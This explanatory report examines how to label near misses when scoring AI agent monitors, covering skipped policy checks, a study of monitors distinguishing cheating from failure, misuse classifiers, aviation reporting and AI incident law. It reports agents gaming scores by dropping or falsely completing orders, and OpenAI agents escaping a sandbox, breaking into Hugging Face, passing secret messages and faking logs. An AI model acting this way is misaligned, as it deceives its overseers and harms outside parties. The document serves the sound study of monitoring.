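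Agents often write down a bad idea and then reject it before acting on it. *AgentDoG2* (2026) gives its judge instructions that refer to executed behaviour, under which a run is safe if the agent meets a malicious instruction and refuses to follow it. A probability test usually gives the same answer, since an idea that agents nearly always reject is unlikely to cause harm. But if the agent acts on the idea, a later repair does not make the run safe.

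People can disagree about why harm was avoided. William Baude recovered his deleted lecture notes from Dropbox, which many people use to share files rather than back them up. Under the OECD's 2023 definition, someone would have to decide whether Dropbox was a safety measure before calling the deletion a near miss. Under the three-part definition, the disagreement affects only which reason goes in the log.

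### Rule violations, mistakes and false alarms

An alarm can also point to a broken rule, a harmless mistake or nothing wrong. The disk clean-up could have produced any of these alarms.

| What the agent did | Broke an instruction? | Dangerous? | An alarm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the protected directory, which a backup restored | Yes | Yes | Correct (near miss) |
| Listed the protected directory's files after an instruction not to open it | Yes | No | False (rule violation only) |
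| Deleted a cache it mistook for old logs, which the software rebuilds by itself | No | No | False (harmless mistake) |
| Ran an approved script with an error that would have wiped a shared disk, had the disk been connected | No | Yes | Correct (near miss) |
| Deleted temporary files it had just created | No | No | False (nothing wrong) |

The last column uses the danger label. A company may also want to know when agents disobey harmlessly, and the alarm in the second row is useful for that. The company should score disobedience under a separate label, because otherwise a monitor could make up for missing dangerous runs by catching trivial violations. The approved script shows that a run can also be dangerous without being disobedient, since the agent did only what someone had authorised.

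Existing test sets often use the single label "unsafe" for more than dangerous runs. *ATBench* lists wasteful execution among its failure modes, even when the agent completes the task correctly. *AgentDoG2* includes unsafe decision patterns such as flawed reasoning and misuse of tools. An advantage of these labels is that they don't require harm to have occurred. However, neither sets a minimum chance of harm, so a monitor's precision on such a test set may be higher or lower than its precision for dangerous runs.

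A run can be a near miss whether or not the monitor raised an alarm, because the term describes only what happened in the run. A false alarm also depends on what the monitor did.

### IBM's study of skipped checks

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured one kind of near miss in AI agents that handle customer requests for a simulated airline. Suppose the airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel, saying they booked this morning. One agent looks up the reservation before cancelling, and another takes the customer's word for it. If the customer is telling the truth, both agents leave the database in the same state, so a benchmark that compares only the final database with the expected one gives both full marks.

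The IBM team counts the second run as a near miss. Its definition separates read-only tools, which fetch information, from tools that change data. Before changing data, the agent must call a read-only tool for each fact that the policy requires. Any tool that returns the fact counts, whether it lists all the customer's reservations or looks up just one. If the agent skipped a required lookup but the database still ended up correct, the run is a near miss.

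Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard to find such runs automatically. ToolGuard is an existing system in which language models turn a written policy into short Python programs called guards. The guard for cancellations, for instance, fetches the reservation and checks whether the booking is less than 24 hours old. ToolGuard normally runs its guards before a tool call and blocks calls that break the policy, but the team instead replayed the guards on finished runs. Each time a guard fetched a fact, a search program checked whether one of the agent's earlier tool calls had supplied that fact. If none had, the program reported a near miss.

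One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, half from an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 and half from one based on Kimi K2.5. Each agent had near misses in 7 percent of its runs. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but about six in ten of the runs it flagged were not near misses, because it failed to detect lookups that the agents had made. The labelled runs included only about 28 near misses, so by Wilson's method the true recall of Claude Sonnet 4's program could be as low as 88 percent. The team also chose that program because it did best on these runs, so the result is biased somewhat upward.

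In the main experiment, six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times, while GPT-4.1 played the customer. The table gives the results, with near-miss counts calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Runs with a data-changing call (of about 200) | Near misses | Near misses as a share of those runs | Policy violations, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
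| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 12 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

The near-miss rates range from 8 to 17 percent. Every near miss ended with the correct database, but the rates are calculated over all runs with a data-changing call, including some that ended with the wrong database. Qwen2.5 made a data-changing call in 144 runs but reached the correct final state in fewer than 80 of all its runs. Its 12 near misses are therefore at least 15 percent of the runs in which it changed data and ended with the correct database. The other models' rates would presumably also be higher if calculated this way, but the published totals are not enough to calculate them.

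The ranking of the models is uncertain because their 95 percent intervals overlap, running from 11 to 26 percent for GPT-5 chat and from 4 to 16 percent for GPT-oss-120b. These intervals are probably too narrow, because four attempts at the same task are likely to resemble each other. The models are also old, so the study is better evidence that such runs exist than of how common they are today.

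GPT-5 chat had the lowest rate of policy violations and the highest rate of near misses. A company that compared the models only by their violations would have preferred the one that most often skipped a check without causing a violation. Across all models, most skipped checks came before a flight change. Agents often failed to check that the new flight was available, and some relied on the payment method from the original booking, which might no longer have been valid.

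### Why a skipped check does not show how likely harm was

A skipped check shows that the agent's process was faulty, because without the check the agent could not tell whether the customer's claim was true. The likelihood of harm depends on facts outside the run. Suppose agents skip the date check in 200 cancellations. If one customer in 100 gives the wrong date, the airline can expect to grant two cancellations that its policy forbids. If one in five lies because customers have learned that the agent believes whatever they say, the airline can expect to grant 40.

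The IBM test treats every skipped check alike, whichever of these rates is correct, but under the three-part definition the rate matters. If the airline sets its limit at a 5 percent chance of a wrongful cancellation and one customer in five gives the wrong date, every skipped check with a truthful customer is a near miss. If only one in 100 does, none of these checks are near misses, although the airline should still fix the agent.

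The benchmark can't be used to estimate the missing rate, because its designers wrote some tasks to challenge the agent's compliance with policy. An airline could estimate the rate by comparing the dates customers gave in a sample of past requests with the actual booking dates. It would need a separate estimate for each kind of check. Rabinovich and colleagues also describe an assistant for a clinic, where a patient's membership level determines the discount. When a patient claims to be a Gold member, virtually all agents calculate the price without looking up the membership. Patients have an obvious reason to lie about this, so the chance of a wrong price may be much higher than the chance of a wrong booking date.

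The IBM test can also fail to flag some near misses. If an agent fetches the reservation but misreads the date, and the outcome is right by luck, the test still treats the decision as informed. It also can't detect a skipped check if ToolGuard failed to turn that part of the policy into code.

### Disposable data and simulated environments

Suppose an agent wipes a database, and the owner later says it was an old test copy that nobody needed. If the agent had found this out before running the command, the run was safe. If it hadn't checked, the reviewer has to estimate how often an unchecked database of this kind holds something people need. The owner's statement may slightly improve that estimate for future cases, but the agent didn't have it when it acted.

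The rule in *HINTBench* is that the judge should disregard what the environment returned. Taken literally, this is too broad for this case, because the environment's earlier responses may be the agent's only evidence that the database was disposable. The reviewer needs those responses to judge the agent's decision, and should ignore only what came back after the command.

A dangerous act in a simulation is harder to classify. Strictly, it fails the first condition, because the people who built the simulation knew that nothing real could break. By that standard, the IBM study had no real near misses, since the airline was fictional and a language model played the customers. But a monitor that recognises a dangerous command in a simulation has worked as intended, so its alarm should not be scored as false.

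The practical solution is to label a simulated run by the danger the same action would have posed in a real environment, and to mark the run as simulated. The company can then use it to measure the monitor's recall without counting it as a real near miss. Counting simulated runs as real would make a team that ran many safety tests appear to have especially dangerous agents.

California's SB 53 also treats tests separately. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a "critical safety incident" includes a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes a further requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Gomez and colleagues found that this deception provision is the only trigger in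 either SB 53 or the EU AI Act that can currently apply without confirmed harm.

An environment counts as simulated only if it is closed off from real systems. If a mock company network contains a working password to a real system, an agent that uses the password can do real damage, so the ordinary definition applies even if the agent believed it was in a test.

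## Failed attempts and misuse whose outcome is never seen

The three-part definition of a near miss works best when a company controls the systems an agent touches, because the company can check what happened and estimate what could have happened. The definition is harder to apply to deliberate misuse. An attack may fail only because the attacker was clumsy, and a successful one may hurt people without the AI developer ever finding out.

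### Intent, attempt, success and harm

Suppose a user tells an agent to change the bank details on a colleague's payroll record so that the colleague's next salary goes to the user. A monitor could look for any of four things: intent (to steal), an attempt (an action in the payroll system toward that aim), success (the record now holds the user's account number), or harm (the colleague doesn't get paid). The same request can end in several ways, and the last row adds an honest mistake for comparison.

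| What happened | Intent | Attempt | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refused | Yes | No | No | No |
| The agent mistyped the account number and the system rejected it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The change went through, but a clerk reversed it before payday | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The change went through and the user received the salary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An honest user updated their own details, but the agent opened the colleague's record by mistake | No | No | No | Yes |

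A monitor that raised an alarm on the first four runs would have precision of 100 percent for intent, 75 percent for attempts, 50 percent for success and 25 percent for harm. Its recall would be 100 percent for the first three targets and 50 percent for harm, because the monitor missed the honest mistake.

Each of these targets differs from danger. The mistyped change is probably a near miss, since only a typing error stopped it, but the refused request is not. The honest mistake may have been dangerous even though nobody intended harm.

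Intent is usually the hardest of the four to label, because users can lie about their aims and an AI system that breaks a rule may just be confused. An attempt can instead be defined by the actions in the log.

### An experiment on cheating and honest failure

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether monitors can tell an agent that cheats from one that merely does bad work. The agent had to match four orders with their delivery records. It could see its score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. Kezendirane deliberately let the agent cheat by removing an unfinished order from the list or by marking an order complete without the delivery records to support it. An honest agent could also get an undeserved score by recording wrong quantities and then marking everything complete.

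An agent's score alone can't distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. In a demonstration with six orders, three scripted agents each scored 100 percent with only half the orders correct. One had made honest mistakes, while the other two had cheated, one by marking three unfinished orders complete and the other by dropping three orders from its list. To label each run, a program replayed the agent's actions and checked for either trick. It then undid any trick in the final state and recalculated the score, which fell to 50 percent for both cheating agents and stayed at 100 percent for the honest one. Using a trick counted as an attempt, and the attempt counted as successful if undoing the trick lowered the score.

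The main test had 60 runs by an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Fourteen contained an attempt, and 12 of those attempts succeeded. Another nine were honest successes and 35 were honest failures, and 29 of those failures had a score above the agent's real progress. Kezendirane left out the remaining two runs because the agent had tried only a third trick, which the labels did not cover.

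The monitors read up to three versions of each record. The shortest contained the task and the agent's final report. This report reveals little, because an agent that has dropped three orders can truthfully report that it completed everything on its list. The next version added the full log of actions and results. The longest also included computed notes on what each action changed, such as whether a removed order was one the task required.

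One main prompt, "list", named the two tricks and told the monitor that nothing else counted as manipulation. The other, "effect", asked whether any action had raised the score without real progress. The table gives the results with the longest record. The AUC compares attempts with the 29 honest failures whose scores were too high.

| Monitor | Prompt | Attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
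|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | List | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3B | Effect | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | List | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | Effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | List | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two-rule program | None | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The 8B model went from missing most attempts to flagging most honest failures when the prompt changed. Gemini was more capable. As the agent, it completed nine of ten plain versions of the task, while the 8B model completed two of ten. As a monitor, it flagged between one and three honest failures under every prompt and record it was given. But with only 14 attempts, its AUC of 0.80 has a 95 percent interval of 0.66 to 0.93, which overlaps heavily with the 8B model's.

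Extra evidence didn't reliably help. With the list prompt, the 8B model caught three more attempts when it was given the computed notes, but it also flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. Gemini caught fewer attempts with the notes than without them.

In a later test with a different agent, the 8B model flagged 48 percent of honest failures and 35 percent of honest successes under the same prompt. Nearly all of those failures had scores below the agent's real progress, so inflated scores can't explain the alarms. The model seems to have flagged ordinary work at a high rate, whether or not the work succeeded.

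The simple program caught every attempt because it checked for the same two tricks that defined the label. It had no rule for the third trick, in which the agent adds extra orders to its list and completes them, so that the unfinished ones make up a smaller share. In 25 scripted runs of the third trick, Gemini raised no alarms under either prompt, although it mentioned the extra orders in most of its explanations. The 8B model, given the log without the notes, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs. But in every explanation it described the agent as removing required orders, when the agent had added unneeded ones. The 8B model gets a perfect score here if only alarms count, but a reviewer who checked its explanation against the log would find it false and might dismiss a correct alarm.

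### Why a failed attack should still count

Kezendirane counted attempts rather than successes, on the grounds that a monitor is meant to flag attempts. In the main test, this choice made little difference because most attempts succeeded. With the effect prompt, counting only successful attempts lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.77 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.62 for the 8B model.

Whether failed attempts count would matter much more with a less competent agent. In the later test, an agent based on Llama 3.2 3B submitted 288 runs and tried one of the three tricks in 13 of them, but raised its score in only two. If only successful attempts counted, a monitor that caught all 13 would have 11 false positives, only because those attempts failed.

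Next year's agents will probably be more competent. The mistyped payroll change differs from the correctly typed one by a digit or two, so a monitor that detects one should detect the other.

People also learn from failed attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. They test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours returned to Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. A label based on success would class all this work as harmless, including the session in which they tried to fix the rocket.

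Some attempts have no realistic chance of working. If an agent tries a single obvious password on a well-protected bank, the run isn't dangerous under the three-part definition, and counting it as a near miss would exaggerate the risk. The attempt is still evidence about the agent, which might try a more effective method next time. The company should label the attempt and the danger separately, so that it can investigate the agent without overstating the risk.

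Failed attempts may also be easier to catch. Anthropic notes that openly malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated actor. If most attempts in a test set are clumsy, recall on that set may overstate recall on skilled attacks, so recall is worth reporting separately for successful and failed attempts.

### When harm happens outside the log

If a user asks a chatbot for a phishing email, the log ends with the text of the email. Someone may lose their savings a month later without knowing that an AI model wrote the message. For a misuse monitor, a case with no recorded harm therefore has an unknown outcome.

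Suppose a misuse monitor raises 1,000 alarms. Investigators confirm harm in 5 cases, rule it out in 45 and learn nothing about the other 950. The share of alarms that led to harm could be from 0.5 percent to 95.5 percent. Counting the unknown cases as harmless gives 0.5 percent, the bottom of that range. Leaving them out gives 10 percent, but this is a fair estimate only if the 50 resolved cases are typical, and investigators tend to pursue the most worrying ones.

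Further investigation narrows this range slowly because much of the missing evidence is in other people's bank accounts and laboratories, so developers mostly label something they can observe instead.

### Labelling the content

When the outcome is unknown, the most common substitute is whether the content breaks a policy. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has other models grade its responses against the company's usage policy, with human review as a check. This needs few resources and no information beyond the conversation. But if a user tricks a model into giving instructions for making a toxin, and the instructions wouldn't work, the content label is positive even though the user got no useful help. Content labels can also miss misuse. Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to get around European trade controls through requests for price quotes, tender documents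 and supplier searches, each of which looked mundane alone.

Developers score their biology and cyber classifiers in much the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as flagging content outside the classifier's scope, and a false negative as failing to flag content inside it. Neither definition depends on whether the user would have hurt anyone. When the classifier flags a request, the system reroutes it to a model with weaker biology skills. At launch, this happened to almost all biology questions. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of rerouted requests by about 85 percent in its tests.

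That figure counts all alarms, whether correct or false. If the new classifier kept every correct alarm on the same traffic, at most 15 percent of the old alarms were correct. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but it doesn't give a rate. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how many correct alarms were lost.

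The meaning of "false positive" can also shift. Anthropic's classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests as a precaution, called the safety margin. The August post calls alarms on very low-risk requests in this band false positives. For cyber classifiers, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 instead uses the term for "uses the classifier is not intended to block", while acknowledging that a wider margin will block some benign uses. Read literally, the second definition excludes harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, so a developer could lower its false positive rate just by widening the band it intends to block.

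Developers plant cases to look for misses, paying people to attack the classifier. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models, describes attacks by human testers, automated evaluations and a bug bounty. The system card reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that would have the most serious consequences. This is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests the classifier catches.

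### Labelling help, accounts and investigations

A developer could instead ask how much practical help the user received. The useless toxin instructions would then count as a negative. Anthropic judged this for a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. It concluded that the help was "primarily clerical", partly because its classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models. Such judgements need experts, who have to guess what the user could have done alone, because a beginner might get important help from an answer that is worthless to a virologist.

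Whether the user got practical help is also a poor label for alarms that block a request. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The user got no help with it, so by this standard the alarm would count as false. But it was one of the most useful alarms in Anthropic's report, because investigating the blocked requests uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of these scientists worked with military institutions.

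Patterns across an account can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. The rocket group split its work over many sessions so that none would show the whole plan, and a monitor that scored each session separately could miss all of them. But accounts don't correspond neatly to people or purposes. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a group building an armed drone swarm had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. If a developer marked every run from those nine accounts as misuse, a monitor would get credit for flagging routine programming. Banned users can also return under new names, as the operator of the platform for life scientists did within days.

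Confirmation by an investigator is the best evidence of the four, because the investigator can combine content, account history and outside information. But investigations are rare, and many start from a monitor's alarm, so a developer who measures recall only on confirmed cases is testing the monitor partly on cases it flagged itself. Investigators also miss things. When Anthropic searched its records for test runs that had unintended internet access, its first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth security incident.

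Even a thorough investigation may not establish whether a user intended or caused harm. In its biology cases, Anthropic confirmed that the scientists had evaded its regional restrictions and, in some cases, hidden the purpose of their work. It banned the accounts but does not assert that the scientists meant any harm.

Content is probably the most workable label for a classifier that reads one exchange at a time, provided that experts also judge practical help on a random sample. It would be unfair to penalise such a classifier for missing a plan that is visible only across fifty sessions. The developer should still measure those misses, but count them against the monitoring system as a whole.

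### Eleven months without a filter

A gap in Anthropic's monitoring shows that the absence of known harm can be weak evidence that no harm occurred. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging of flags.

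Those months would have looked perfect to anyone judging by flags or known harm, because nothing was recording flags, and harm from a biological weapon might take years to appear or never be traced to a conversation. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low.

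After Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. This produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 chosen at random from the 378. They found a handful of conversations with potential dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

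The review is much better evidence than the empty log, but it could have missed real misuse. Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, such as testing the model by attacking it. That person's requests would look like everyone else's in the 378 transcripts, of which staff read fewer than a tenth. If one in ten of those transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of it about 4 percent of the time. The result also depends on how many harmful messages Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag. It read people's requests but not the models' answers, so its flags don't measure how much help anyone received.

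An outside tip revealed a separate breach on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them direct access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, this included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that when people claim to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance they bypassed them entirely rather than getting content past them. Anthropic says the gap the contractors used makes other unknown gaps more likely.

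Recall measured only on traffic that a monitor reads excludes such gaps. If a monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs it reads, but a fifth of all dangerous runs never reach it, its recall over the whole system is 72 percent. The developer must count the unread traffic to estimate that figure, and for eleven months Anthropic did not know it had any unread traffic on these platforms.

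## Near-miss reporting and whether near misses predict accidents

A danger label gives a monitor credit for catching runs that did no harm. That credit is deserved only if such runs help predict future harm. Aviation has relied for fifty years on the idea that near misses help predict accidents, and safety researchers have tested it in factories and on railways and roads. Lawmakers are now deciding how far to apply it to AI.

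### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

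The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would be less likely to trust the programme because the agency also punishes pilots who break its rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which can't punish pilots, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it.

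Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Selected reports go into a public database.

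Filing a report also gives limited protection from punishment. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it records the violation but imposes no fine or suspension, provided that four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

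Because of the second condition, a pilot who misreads a clearance and flies toward a mountain can use the waiver only if there is no accident.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received only 8,846, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month, or roughly one for every 250 reports.

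### What voluntary reports can show

A single report can be enough to reveal a hazard. In 2023, NASA alerted the FAA to a problem with a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA found that one of the pilots' charts and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it, and arranged a correction without needing to know how many crews had turned the wrong way.

Reports are much less useful for estimating how often something happens. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 percent. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't mean that flying became 39 percent safer. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for the drop in flights, but not for changes in people's willingness to report. In another voluntary programme, reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety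 Review* (2025) suggests that the season, better safety or lower participation could explain the fall, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

The reports do give a rough minimum for the number of incidents. Between 1988 and 1994, people reported 34,404 cases of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude, so probably at least about that many occurred, and perhaps far more. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that NASA does not verify the reports, so even this minimum depends on honest and accurate reporting. In Elkan and Noto's terms, the reported events are labelled positives, but they are not a random sample, because a pilot who suspects that the FAA noticed a mistake has more reason to file a report than one whose mistake nobody saw.

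An AI developer is better placed than NASA to estimate how common near misses are, because its logs can include runs that nobody reports and it can read a random sample of them. Outsiders have only what developers disclose. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of the most advanced models that had publicly disclosed containment failures. By September, Meta had also disclosed an incident, so its earlier silence had been poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

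### Heinrich's ratio and common causes

The argument that near misses predict accidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent the major injury by reducing the 300 harmless accidents. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his count. In 1969, Frank Bird studied a much larger set of industrial accidents and found 600 near misses for each serious injury.

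Heinrich's figures imply that *h*, the chance that a dangerous event ends in harm, is 1 in 330 (0.3 percent) for major injuries. If *h* were the same for every kind of event, a company could count its near misses and calculate how many accidents to expect.

Studies of real driving show how much *h* can vary. Dingus, Klauer and colleagues fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors for *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (2006) and recorded 69 crashes, most of them minor, and 761 near-crashes. Conflicts with the vehicle in front produced 15 crashes and 380 near-crashes, or about one crash for every 25 near-crashes. Events involving only one vehicle, such as running off the road, produced 24 crashes and 48 near-crashes, or one for every two. Ranking the two types by near-crashes would put conflicts with the vehicle in front far ahead, even though single-vehicle events produced more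 crashes.

A weaker claim, the common-cause hypothesis, is that near misses and accidents have the same causes and that luck determines which one occurs. It could be true even if the ratio varies by kind of event. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, tested the hypothesis on British railway reports. They sorted causes into 21 types and compared each type's share among near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths. The shares differed significantly for only three types. This supports the hypothesis, but a study of this kind can miss modest differences. In *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010), Guo, Klauer and colleagues found no evidence that crashes and near-crashes in the 100-car data had different causal mechanisms. But near-crashes gave biased estimates of how much a given factor raises the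 risk of a crash.

The hypothesis is weaker when minor and serious events differ in kind. The US Chemical Safety Board found that before a 2005 explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery, the company had relied on a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. The rate of injuries such as slips and falls is a poor indicator of whether a tower is about to overflow with flammable liquid. In *Accidents and fatal accidents*, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more common when reported accidents were less common. Under-reporting of minor accidents might explain part of this pattern, but it would also make the count of minor accidents a poor guide to deaths.

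### Which near misses should earn a monitor credit

The evidence supports crediting a monitor for catching a near miss only when the event could have led to the harm the company is worried about. Suppose 170 of the company's 180 near misses are deletions that backups reversed, and in the other 10 an agent almost sent confidential data to an outsider. A monitor that catches 160 of the deletions and none of the near leaks has a recall of 89 percent on all near misses, but if the company bought it to prevent leaks, its recall on the relevant cases is zero.

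The company can avoid the refinery's mistake by reporting recall separately for each kind of harm. The alarm on the deleted directory then counts fully toward recall for data loss and not at all toward recall for leaks. Deletions so outnumber leaks that a pooled figure would hide the monitor's failure to catch leaks.

Deletions and leaks may have a common cause, such as an agent's habit of acting without checking, but a developer who claims this should have to show it. The developer could test whether the agents that skip checks before deleting files also skip them before sending email, and whether training that reduces one problem reduces the other. Even if both were true, a shared cause would not guarantee that the monitor can detect both problems, and it would still have missed all ten leaks.

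A reviewer can decide whether an event lies on a path to a particular harm by writing out the steps that lead to that harm. To leak data, an agent might find a password it was not given, log in, copy the files and send them out. A run that stops after the login is partway along this path, but breaking a file-naming rule is not a step on it. Nuclear engineers do this more formally, with models of how an event at a plant could progress to reactor damage.

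### What AI incident laws count

AI laws require developers to report very few near misses. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically. The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. Two require death or injury, resulting either from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from the developer losing control of the model. The third is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, the deception provision, covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

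SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a developer to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public, within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the law's definition of an incident covers only events that caused harm. A similar rule in aviation would have required a report on the crash of TWA 514 but not on the flight that missed the same mountain.

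The EU's AI Act also generally requires harm before an incident must be reported. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions near misses only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part, according to the news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing.

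At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had concluded in July that the law arguably did not apply. Nobody had been injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception provision might apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the required link to catastrophic risk would be the hardest to establish.

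The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation seems too broad. In late August, after Snow's statement, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but does little to show a greater risk of catastrophe.

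If OpenAI had used SB 53's definition as its ground truth, an alarm on this attack would have been a false positive, even though the agents had broken into a real company. If the ground truth were instead unauthorised access to another company's systems, the breach would count as realized harm. It could also have been a near miss for something worse, but to judge that, a reviewer would have to say what else the agents could have reached and how likely they were to do serious damage there.

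Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often emerge only after an investigation. A developer has to file a report only if the model was being deceptive, but officials may need the report to find that out. They would rather base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Under that test, an unexpected escape from a sandbox would qualify even if it hurt no one.

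GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, but the EU rules do not require an outside investigation. OpenAI voluntarily let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

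In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### The case for a narrow threshold

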